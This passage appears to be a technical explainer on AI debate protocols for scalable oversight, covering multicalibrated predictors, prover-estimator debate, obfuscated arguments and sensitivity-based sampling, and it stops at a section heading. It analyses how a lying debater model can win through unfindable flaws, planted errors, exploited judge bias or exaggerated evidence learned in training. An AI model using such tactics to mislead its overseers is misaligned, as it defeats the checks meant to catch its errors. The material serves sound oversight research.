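3. For every input and outcome, add η*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*)) to the probability if the test's average is higher on true outcomes, and subtract it if it is lower. The step size η is a small number.
4. For each input, replace the resulting numbers with the nearest probability distribution, and return to step 2.

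The code-review example has two outcomes, so the predictor starts at 50 percent for every change. Let δ be 0.02 and η be 0.01, and suppose there are two tests, "has a flaw" and "has a flaw and touches permissions". The first test's advantage is 40 points, so the construction lowers every prediction by half a point. After 77 such steps the predictions are at 11.5 percent and the first test's advantage is below δ. The construction then uses the second test to raise the predictions for permissions changes alone. If it keeps alternating between the two tests, it stops after 103 steps, with predictions of 20.5 percent for permissions changes and 9.5 percent for the rest. These still differ from the true rates of 30 and 5 percent, because an error of 9.5 points on a fifth of the cases gives an advantage of only 1.9 points, which is below δ.

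To see why the construction always stops, let *D* be the squared distance between *h* and *g*, summed over outcomes and averaged over inputs. It starts below 1 and can't fall below 0. The advantage of *f* is the average over inputs of the sum over *z* of (*g* − *h*) × *f*, so it measures how far *f* points from *h* towards *g*. Expanding the square shows that after step 3 the distance is at most

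*D* − 2ηδ + η²|*Z*|.

The last term bounds the overshoot, since *f*² is at most 1 for each of the |*Z*| outcomes. With η = δ/|*Z*|, each step reduces *D* by at least δ²/|*Z*|. Step 4 can't increase the distance, because *g* is itself a probability distribution. So there are at most |*Z*|/δ² steps, or 5,000 in the code-review example. Dwork and colleagues use this argument for yes-or-no outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a bound of the same order from a general theorem on online gradient descent, using steps that shrink over time.

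The finished predictor is a circuit that repeats the recorded steps for each input. Each step evaluates one test on all |*Z*| outcomes and then finds the nearest distribution, which takes a number of operations proportional to |*Z*|. The circuit has on the order of |*Z*|²/δ² gates, each of which may call a test. For three subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is 6,400 gates, ignoring constant factors. For ten subclaims it is about 100 million, because |*Z*| doubles with every extra subclaim.

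Cryptographers had found a similar exponential growth in complexity when simulating a short piece of leaked information. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (Skorski, 2015) gives a simulator of size O(*s* × 2^(5ℓ)/ε²) for ℓ leaked bits. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses this connection to carry over from cryptography a lower bound on how complex a predictor must be relative to the tests it must pass. The bound applies to every construction that calls the tests as black boxes and only on the current input, as all published algorithms did at the time.

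### A predictor that exists but that nobody can compute

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their procedure "cannot be run". To find a test with an advantage of δ, the procedure must compare Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain in a hard debate. The true answers affect only which tests the circuit records, their order and their signs. Given that list of tests, the circuit is small and fast, but the proof gives no feasible way to find the list.

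An equilibrium argument requires only that this circuit exist. If Bob's permitted strategies include it, a best response does at least as well. But in training, Bob has to find a good strategy from the rewards he receives, and the construction does not guarantee that he will.

### Learning from recorded outcomes

The prospects are better when the truth eventually becomes known, as when users find the flaws in last year's code changes. Recorded outcomes can then replace *g*. Dwork and colleagues calculate that estimating the advantage of every test in a class *F* takes on the order of log|*F*|/ε² examples. The simplest method draws a new sample for each of the roughly 1/ε² steps, so it needs about log|*F*|/ε⁴ examples in total. With a million tests and ε = 0.1, that is around 140,000 examples, ignoring constants. Reusing one sample is risky because the later predictions depend on it, so a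 chance pattern in the data could be mistaken for a real one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce the number of examples with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence the result.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled an open question by proving that, for yes-or-no outcomes, an error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that this many are enough. The error is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by how often each prediction occurs, in the group where it is largest. Calibration without groups takes only about 1/ε² examples, because a predictor can estimate the overall rate and state it for every case. For ε = 0.01, adding groups raises the requirement from roughly ten thousand examples to a million.

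A fixed number of groups doesn't raise the exponent. Three groups, for example, divide the cases into at most eight cells, and estimating the rate in each cell is enough. But the exponent rises to 3 even when the number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε). In the paper's hardest case, a multicalibrated predictor has to recover the true probability at about 1/ε separate points, and estimating each to within about ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

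Predicting several things at once takes more examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an exponent of *d* + 2 on 1/ε for predicting *d* averages, so predicting three probabilities together would take about 1/ε⁵ examples, or ten billion for ε = 0.01. The lower bounds apply to the hardest data, so a particular application may need far fewer.

Even with enough data, someone has to find the test that exposes an error. Trying every test takes time proportional to the number of tests, which is infeasible if the class contains all circuits with a 100-bit description. We can treat the search as a learning problem by labeling each code change with its outcome (1 for a flaw, 0 for none) minus its prediction. Under the flat 10 percent prediction, these labels average 0.2 for permissions changes. A learning algorithm that finds a rule correlated with the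 labels has found a group where the predictor is wrong.

This is a problem in agnostic learning, where examples come from an unknown joint distribution of inputs and labels (Kanade, 2026). The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best rule in a class, even if no rule fits perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration for a collection of groups is about as hard as a weak form of agnostic learning for the same collection. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that auditing a predictor and agnostic learning also reduce to each other when there are more than two outcomes.

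Ordinary training may sometimes do the search without being designed to. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that if a test correlates with a network's errors by β, adding a correction based on that test reduces the squared loss by at least β². A slightly larger network can include the correction. So if the best slightly larger network has almost the same loss, no test that a network of that size could include correlates strongly with the original network's errors. Since the loss can't fall below zero, it can drop sharply at only a few sizes, and near-optimal networks of most other sizes are multicalibrated. The result assumes that training finds a network close to the best of its size, which is also hard in the worst case.

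These methods all need recorded outcomes, but a debate produces few. The judge rules on one small claim at the end, and nobody records whether the subclaims above it were true. For debate, the shortage of data is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of Bob's circuit.

### Rare cases and stronger checkers

A predictor can pass every test in its class and still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues note that their results show how to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. Whether this is acceptable depends on who checks the predictions. In a debate, Bob's probabilities mainly have to hold up against Alice, and the tests are small programs that can call her strategy. If she knows which interval contains the factor and uses this in her strategy, some test will show that Bob's 10 percent is wrong, and the construction will build the same knowledge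 into his circuit. But someone outside the debate who can factor *x* has no such protection when relying on his 10 percent.

The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. With δ = 0.02, the predictions can be arbitrary for a group that makes up 1 percent of the code changes, since even completely wrong predictions there give an advantage of only one percentage point. This is a serious problem for the company if the group contains the changes to the encryption code. Getting within ten percentage points on such a group requires δ = 0.001, which multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 400. The average is taken over the inputs Bob faces, which in a debate depend on how Alice splits her claims, so he may need new probabilities when she changes her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that some average-case analysis is unavoidable, but they leave open how to make that precise.

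A checker can also improve after the predictor is finished, for example by obtaining new information. A person's genome may identify them uniquely but contain nothing about whether they will repay a loan, so a bank statement makes new tests possible. Dwork and colleagues suggest continuing the construction from the existing predictor with the enlarged class of tests. Each successful test still moves the predictor closer to the truth, so the checker can force only about 1/ε² corrections in total, however many times it improves.

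Tests with more computing power are harder to handle, because the standard construction produces a predictor larger than the tests it passes. *Supersimulators* (2025) shows that some predictors can pass tests larger than themselves. The designer can't choose the predictor's size freely, but a suitable size always exists within a bounded range. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a version in which the designer chooses in advance how much larger the tests may be. If they may be twice the predictor's size, the bound on the predictor's size roughly triples at each of about 1/ε² stages. For ε = 0.1, the bound grows to about 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, times the starting size. A bound of |*Z*|²/δ² is feasible only because the size of the tests is fixed first and Bob may use more computation than they do.

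## Prover-estimator debate

An obfuscated argument defeats Bob in recursive debate because he has to name the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, he only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and in which direction. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't find an error in his probabilities either, and she receives almost no reward.

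### One debate, round by round

Suppose Alice supports her claim about the code change with ten pieces of evidence, such as the results of ten different tests. Everyone agrees that the claim stands if at least six of them hold up. Each piece of evidence is a subclaim that she can split in the same way. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw with that probability comes out "true" or "false". Alice receives a small first reward if it matches her answer.
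2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into *q* subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for that claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Adding these up gives a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the claim under discussion. If Alice said "too low", she receives the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse, and "about right" earns nothing.
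5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the claim under discussion, together with Bob's probability for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After *d* splits, the judge answers the small question that remains. Alice receives the difference between that answer and Bob's probability, counted in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice receives. Step 4 needs no human because it only checks whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are consistent with the one he gave for the claim above them. In the last step, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice can't tailor it to Bob's estimates.

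The rewards grow by a factor of ρ from each stage to the next. The judge's answer has weight 1, the check on the last split has weight 1/ρ, and so on back to the first reward, which has weight 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

### What an honest prover needs

The first condition, provability, is that one of Alice's available strategies correctly answers the original question, every subclaim in the decomposition and every question that goes to the judge. She may fail on a small fraction of the original questions. Irving explained why the theory needs this condition in a reply to a comment on his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen. An algebraic encoding, such as the low-degree polynomials used in single-prover arguments, can spread any fact over a vast number of points. This would supply plenty of evidence for every claim, but Alice would have no feasible way to work out the answers.

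The second condition is stability. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is within *e* of its truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A decomposition is stable with parameter ρ if the verdict drawn from his probabilities is then wrong with probability at most ρ*e*, however he correlates the subclaims.

If all ten pieces of evidence are sound and six are enough, ρ is 2. With an error of at most *e* on each, the expected number of "false" draws is at most 10*e*. A wrong verdict requires at least five "false" draws, so its probability is at most 2*e*. If the claim instead needs all ten pieces, a single "false" draw overturns it, and ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to a common check in meta-analysis, in which researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

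### Why lying costs Bob more than it gains

The completeness theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) when both conditions hold, even if Bob has unlimited computing power. In an example debate with one split and ρ = 2, the three weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the claim and all ten pieces of evidence are true. The table gives Alice's expected reward at each stage for three ways Bob could play.

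| Bob's probabilities | First reward | Consistency check | Judge's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each subclaim | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10% for the claim, 100% for each subclaim | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 10% for the claim, 55% for each subclaim | 0.025 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.475 |

In the second row, Bob lies about the claim and then tells the truth about the evidence, so the verdict contradicts his earlier estimate of 10 percent. In the third, he avoids the contradiction by giving a 90 percent chance that a random five of the ten pieces are false. This lowers his estimate that any given piece is true to 55 percent, and the judge's answer shows that this estimate is wrong. Bob does best by telling the truth from the start.

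The growing rewards make this work at any depth. Bob can support a large error about a claim with errors about its subclaims that are smaller by a factor of ρ, but each unit of error then costs him ρ times as much. Let *e*ₖ be his error on the claim under discussion when *k* splits remain. If Alice always picks the subclaim where he is furthest from the truth, stability means that the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρ*e*ₖ₋₁. Her expected reward from that check is therefore at least

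(*e*ₖ − ρ*e*ₖ₋₁)/ρᵏ = *e*ₖ/ρᵏ − *e*ₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹.

Adding these terms over all the splits cancels everything in the middle and leaves *e*_d/ρᵈ − *e*₀. The judge's answer adds *e*₀, and the first reward adds (1 − *e*_d)/ρ^(*d*+1). Since ρ ≥ 1, the total is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

With ten subclaims per round, six rounds and ρ = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/128. In ordinary recursive debate of the same size, the reward gap was two millionths.

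### A flaw that nobody can find

Now suppose Alice lies, and her claim is true only if all *q* subclaims are true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither player can guess which better than at random. Bob may still know that the original claim is false, for example because a quick test shows that a number is composite. He gives the claim a probability of 0, so Alice gets no first reward. He then assigns each subclaim a probability of 1/*q* of being the false one.

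Every draw from these probabilities contains exactly one false subclaim, so the verdict is always 0 and agrees with Bob's estimate. With *q* = 10, each subclaim has a probability of 90 percent. If Alice picks one, calls the estimate too low and sends the subclaim to the judge, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her expected reward is zero. If there are more rounds, Bob can do the same again, giving 99 percent to each subclaim of the next split.

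The general proof uses the indistinguishability construction, which gives Bob probabilities that small programs calling Alice's strategies can't tell from the truth. Her rewards for spotting his errors are themselves the output of such programs, so she can earn very little from them. On average over the questions, her payoff is at most

Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an allowance for Bob's remaining errors. Alice can be dishonest, her argument can be unstable and her subclaims can be infeasible to settle, and this bound still holds. Stability and provability matter only for completeness.

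### What "comparable compute" means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's. In the revised theorem, he needs a circuit with on the order of

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η²

gates, each of which may call one of Alice's strategies. Here *n* is the length of the claim in bits. The bound does not depend on how hard the subclaims are. In the factoring example, Bob no longer has to do anything as hard as factoring, which is a real improvement over recursive debate.

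The multiple can still be very large, because it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 512 for three subclaims and about 1.07 billion for ten. Bob keeps a probability for each of the 2^*q* combinations, and the construction that finds these probabilities accounts for a factor of 2^(2*q*). Adding them up to get each subclaim's own probability takes on the order of 2^*q* further operations, which would explain the remaining factor of 2^*q*.

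The allowance η also has to be small. If Alice answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, her payoff is at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, while she would earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) by answering honestly. Lying is therefore unprofitable only if γ/ρ^(*d*+1) exceeds η. Keeping the fraction of wrong answers to about ε requires an η of about ε/ρ^(*d*+1). The equilibrium theorem uses an η of this size and shows that, whenever Alice commits first and Bob responds as well as he can, the fraction of questions she answers wrongly is at most a small multiple of ε.

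For ten subclaims, six rounds, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.1, η is 1/1,280. If the claim is 1,000 bits long, the bound on Bob's circuit is about 6 × 10²⁰ gates, ignoring constant factors. The complete argument has only a million leaves, so checking all of them would take far less computation. With three subclaims per round, any two of which are enough, ρ falls to 1.5 and the bound falls to about 1.6 × 10¹² gates, but the complete argument then has only 729 leaves.

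The advantage is that the bound on Bob's compute grows more slowly than the number of leaves. In the example with ten subclaims, a seventh round multiplies the number of leaves by ten but Bob's bound by only about 5.4, and that factor falls towards four as the debate gets longer. The bound falls below the number of leaves after 48 rounds, when the argument has 10⁴⁸ leaves. These figures describe the circuit that the proof constructs, and a trained Bob might need much less compute. But the theorem does not show that a debater with, say, ten times Alice's compute can play Bob's role in a debate of practical size.

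### The error in the 2025 preprint

The 2025 preprint defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. The revised version corrects this by using each subclaim's marginal probability, which averages over the possible answers to the other subclaims.

The difference is large when subclaims can fail together. In the example with ten pieces of evidence, suppose Bob can be off by at most 4 percentage points on each. If this limit applies to every conditional probability, the failures can't cluster more than independent failures would. The chance that five or more fail is then about 0.002 percent, and the argument looks extremely robust. If the limit applies only to the marginal probabilities, Bob can assign an 8 percent chance to five random pieces failing at once. The old definition therefore overstated how stable an argument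 is against a Bob who can correlate his errors.

Conditional probabilities also expose an honest Bob to attack. Suppose exactly one of three subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob's marginal probability that each is true is two thirds. But once the draws for the first two come out true, his conditional probability for the third has to be 0. In the 2025 protocol, Alice could continue the debate on the third subclaim with Bob committed to 0. She would win the point two times out of three, although his uncertainty was reasonable. If he gave marginal probabilities instead, he would be committed only to two thirds.

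The correction also affects which arguments count as stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in 2025 that whenever each human-judged question has enough independent evidence, some version of the argument is stable. Their construction replaces each answer with a majority vote, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, this voting doesn't make the argument stable.

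For example, suppose a conclusion needs ten facts, so ρ is 10, and Alice supports each fact with a majority vote over nine pieces of evidence. Bob can claim that one of the ten facts, chosen at random, fails because five of its nine pieces are false. In his account, each piece is false with probability 1/10 × 5/9, or about 5.6 percent, yet the conclusion is always false. The added evidence has only raised ρ from 10 to 18. It doesn't help if the real pieces of evidence are independent, because Bob's probabilities don't have to be. Alice needs an argument whose conclusion still holds when several steps fail, wherever they occur, and adding support to each fact separately doesn't produce one.

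### True arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose Alice's claim is true but depends on all ten subclaims in each of six rounds, so all million leaves must be true. If the rewards are set for ρ = 2, Bob can give the claim a probability of 0, its subclaims 90 percent, the next level 99 percent, and so on, until he gives a single leaf 99.9999 percent. His estimates are consistent throughout, and the last is off by only a millionth when the judge answers. An honest Alice earns that millionth, whereas a stable argument would have earned her at least 1/128. Setting ρ to 10 restores the guarantee, but the guaranteed reward is then only 10⁻⁷.

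Bob would give almost the same probabilities against an obfuscated argument of this shape. Long mathematical proofs have the same structure, since every step must be correct. Barnes made this point in her comments on the 2025 post. She read the original definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, and added that an argument must also be compact. She thinks the important quantity is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying as the debate moves down the tree.

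An honest Alice also needs the two conditions to hold on nearly every question. Where they fail, she can lose far more than the 1/128 she normally earns, so a few failures could cancel her average reward. The equilibrium theorem requires the failure rate to be much smaller than ε/ρ^(*d*+1), which is less than one question in a thousand in the six-round example.

### Averages and the order of play

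Soundness is a guarantee about average payoffs, so the payoff from one debate is weak evidence about who was right. In the example of the hidden flaw, a lying Alice comes out ahead nine times in ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aim to give the debaters the right incentives in training, and do not claim that the judge can settle each question. Developers could still use Alice's average payoff to detect failed training, since it should fall below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments that she knows to be true. This test works only if Bob is close to his best response, because Alice can also earn a high payoff by exploiting a badly trained opponent.

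The guarantee for Bob is also weaker than in doubly-efficient debate, where honest play works against any opponent. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that Bob's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. They consider training for dominant strategies much more stable and tractable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

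The result also assumes that Bob can use whatever Alice knows. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, as would be the case if she had planted it. Irving replied that the theory gives both players the same heuristics. In practice, this would mean using similar models and letting Bob attend to Alice's reasoning or context. Irving expects a stronger or very different Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against, and he concluded that any result of this kind needs a "B knows what A knows" condition. The assumption is more plausible when both debaters are copies of one model than when a small, trusted model has to check a stronger one.

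The proofs also treat human judgment as correct. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested that if people systematically rate gloomy claims as improbable, Alice could choose subclaims that trigger the bias. Bob would then have to either contradict the judge or give inconsistent probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem. He thought some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of bias, but did not say this one was.

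### Does the protocol solve obfuscation?

Barnes argued that the result should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She found the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, a bit misleading. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had set the goal of finding a mechanism that favours the correct answer whenever a model can efficiently find it. A protocol that rejects correct answers because they lack a stable argument falls short of that goal, even if it never accepts an incorrect one.

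Irving replied, "I agree with this!" His post with Brown-Cohen presents the paper's construction as one way to get stable arguments, and leaves open how many real questions have them. In the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the protocol "mitigates" the problem. So they and Barnes disagree little about what the theorems establish.

Pfau thought the result should matter more to people who had feared that obfuscation would let a liar win. The new protocol penalizes fragile arguments, so an honest Alice with a robust argument earns a higher reward than a liar can. This is progress on soundness, but the Bob needed to secure it may be very large and hard to find.

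How much completeness the protocol loses depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which is an empirical question. Pfau proposed testing it with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof that the textbook doesn't use. The honest debater would then have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since trained language models on the protocol end to end, using long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. But better training would not remove the problem of fragile arguments, because Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can avoid it.

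## Debate that samples subclaims by sensitivity

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, but computing his probabilities may take an enormous circuit. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems that requires less of him. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob picks one subclaim at random to examine. He bases each subclaim's odds of being picked on the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know whether any particular subclaim is true.

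### How many errors a conclusion can survive

Suppose an AI agent writes a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject, at least 50, support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26 percent) of finding a false subclaim by picking one of the 66 at random. He can ignore the other 33, because mistakes about them alone can't make her conclusion false. If Alice claims the support of two-thirds of a very large number of papers, Bob's minimum chance is about (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4.

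If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single mistake overturns her conclusion. Checking one of those 50 at random finds the mistake only 2 percent of the time.

Fractional block sensitivity measures this difference for any rule that combines subclaims into a verdict. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them changes the verdict. When she says 66 of 99 papers, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. When she says 50 of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself.

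Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block *B* add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total that achieves this:

ρ = min (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q), where Σ *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims *i* in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*.

In the 66-of-99 case, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. In the 50-of-99 case, each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, it falls in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ.

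This is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all sums of the unknowns. It is the dual of the program that defines fractional block sensitivity, which gives weights *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 to the blocks instead:

ρ = max Σ *w*(*B*), where Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks *B* that contain *i*, for every subclaim *i*.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two programs as hitting and packing problems, and a standard theorem gives them the same optimal value. The programs also describe a game of hide-and-seek between a liar and Bob. If the liar falsifies block *B* with probability *w*(*B*)/ρ, each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ, so Bob's chance of picking a false one is at most 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ is also the smallest stability parameter of the same split in prover-estimator debate.

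The best weights are often unequal. Suppose Alice's code change is safe if one permissions function is correct and at least six of ten tests hold up, and she claims that all eleven subclaims are true. The function gets a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/5, so ρ is 3 and Bob examines the function a third of the time. If only the function is broken, picking a subclaim uniformly would find the fault one time in eleven. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues correspond to the special case where equal weights are good enough.

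### The protocol

Before the debate, the parties agree on the number of splits *d*, a limit ρ on sensitivity, and the rule for combining subclaims. The debate then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question and has to defend that answer.
2. She splits the question into *q* subclaims and says whether each is true. If the agreed rule, applied to her answers, doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.
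3. Bob computes the weights. If they total more than ρ, her argument is too sensitive and she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After *d* splits, the judge answers the small question that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

The obfuscated argument about factoring fails at step 3 if the limit is 4. Alice says that none of ten intervals contains a factor, and one mistake would overturn her conclusion, so the sensitivity is 10. To pass Bob's check, she needs an argument whose conclusion survives a few mistakes. But if its conclusion is false, many of its subclaims must be false too, and random picks can find them.

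### Bob's chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer. Let *B* be the set of subclaims that she answers wrongly.

She is defending the wrong verdict, and her answers must give that verdict under the agreed rule, or she would have lost at step 2. Reversing her answers on *B* makes them all correct, which changes the verdict to the right one. So *B* is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, because she passed step 3. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which subclaims are in it.

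If he does, Alice has to defend a wrong answer at the next level, where the same argument applies. She can adapt each split to Bob's earlier picks, but the bound holds at every level whatever happened before. After *d* splits, the chance that she has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer is at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and the judge rejects any wrong answer that remains.

The table gives the number of runs needed to catch a lie with 99 percent probability, and the number of leaves in the complete argument.

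| Alice's answers at each split | ρ | Splits | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 true, 6 needed | 2 | 6 | 1 in 64 | 293 | 1 million |
| 66 of 99 true, 50 needed | 4 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,700 | 9.5 billion |
| 50 of 99 true, 50 needed | 50 | 5 | 1 in 312.5 million | 1.4 billion | 9.5 billion |
| All 10 true, all needed | 10 | 6 | 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 1 million |

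In the second row, Alice gives 99 answers at each of five splits, or about 2.3 million answers over 4,700 runs. This is far less work than writing out 9.5 billion leaves. Most of the saving comes from the robustness of the argument. If Bob picked uniformly from all 99 papers, he would waste a third of his picks at each level and need about 7.6 times as many runs. In the last row, sampling is worse than checking every leaf.

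The proof requires the agreed rule to give the right verdict whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, which may be hard to ensure in ordinary language. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this for each split. If the link between the evidence and the claim is in doubt, Alice can add it as another subclaim. A single mistake about the link would overturn her conclusion, so this adds 1 to the sensitivity. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that most computations in practice will contain at least one such critical step. Raising ρ from 4 to 5 at each of five splits triples the number of runs.

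The proof works even if the pieces of evidence aren't independent. If 17 papers are wrong for the same reason, they still form a sensitive block, and Bob still finds one of them with the same probability. But if all 99 papers use one misleading dataset, the majority may be a poor guide to the truth, and sampling can't correct a bad rule for combining them. AISI warns that people can become overconfident when many apparently independent pieces of evidence come from a single source.

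### One run and many runs

Li and colleagues claim two main improvements over prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both players. The value of both improvements depends on how many times the players run the debate.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities can be badly wrong on a rare group of questions, such as changes to encryption code. The sampling protocol's bound of ρ⁻ᵈ holds for every false claim, however rare, even if Alice has unlimited computing power and planted the flaw herself, and Bob has no idea where it is. The protocol therefore doesn't need Irving's "B knows what A knows" condition.

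A single verdict is still weak evidence. With ρ = 4 and five splits, a lying Alice can win 99.9 percent of runs. To settle one question with confidence, the players have to repeat the debate thousands of times, under the rule that Alice loses overall if she loses any run.

In a single run, honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice if she can find a true argument that stays within the sensitivity limit and can answer all its subclaims, because she is then certain to win whatever Bob does. However, the incentive is small. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, lying lowers her expected score by at least 2/1,024, or about 0.002, against a Bob who follows the protocol. With the length penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens from the code-review example, she may score higher by lying if the lie saves about 200 tokens.

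If she has no such argument, honesty can be the worse choice. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support a true claim. An honest Alice reports this and loses at step 3. If she says 66 instead, only 16 of her answers are false, and Bob picks one of them less than a quarter of the time. As long as she can defend her true answers, she wins at least three runs in four. Over 4,700 runs, Bob would almost certainly catch the exaggeration, so she would lose either way. But if training rewards her for single runs, she will learn to exaggerate the evidence for true claims that it only narrowly supports.

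For Bob, sampling is not strictly dominant in a single run. If Alice always puts a false subclaim first, he would win every time by picking the first one, whereas sampling may catch her only once in 1,024 runs. But sampling gives him a guarantee against every strategy Alice could use. If her answer is wrong, sampling over 4,700 runs gives him at least a 99 percent chance of winning, so no other strategy can improve his chance by more than one percentage point. Honesty is therefore dominant for Bob in the repeated protocol, up to a small error that shrinks as the number of runs grows. If he doubles the number of runs, he can follow his suspicions in half of them and keep the same guarantee.

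Repetition makes small mistakes more harmful to an honest Alice. If she mispredicts one in a thousand of the judge's answers, she has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 4,700 runs without a loss. The robustness of her argument doesn't protect her, because Bob may reach a leaf that she got wrong even if her conclusion is right. Allowing her a few losses doesn't help either, because at that error rate she loses about as often as a careful liar. For the judge to tell them apart by counting losses, her error rate has to be well below ρ⁻ᵈ.

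One human judgment is enough for the whole set of runs if Bob can predict the judge's answer at each leaf well. He can then send the judge a single question on which he expects Alice to be wrong.

### What Bob has to compute

Bob's strategy depends on solving the linear program, and Li and colleagues don't say how the solving time grows with *q*. The program has only *q* weights to find, but it has a constraint for every sensitive block, and there can be up to 2^*q* − 1 sensitive blocks. Ten subclaims give at most 1,023 constraints, which a laptop can handle almost instantly, but 99 subclaims could give about 6 × 10²⁹.

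For many useful rules, Bob doesn't need to list the blocks. In a majority vote, the papers Alice counts as supporting the claim are interchangeable, so they get equal weights and Bob can find ρ with one division. For arbitrary rules, even deciding whether a sensitive block exists is as hard as the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient general algorithm.

*Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* studies a simpler version of the measure. This version is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. For a rule on *q* subclaims, given as a table of *N* = 2^*q* entries, the obvious way to compute it takes time proportional to *N*^2.585 log *N*, so each extra subclaim multiplies the time by about six. A practical protocol would have to limit *q* or allow only rules whose sensitivity is easy to compute, such as votes and checklists.

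This still takes much less computation than prover-estimator debate, where the bound on Bob's circuit contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) even for a simple majority vote. With ten subclaims per split, six splits and ρ = 2, that bound was about 6 × 10²⁰ gates. In the sampling protocol, Bob gives each of the ten subclaims a weight of 1/5 and picks one at random.

### Why a black-box checker can't do much better

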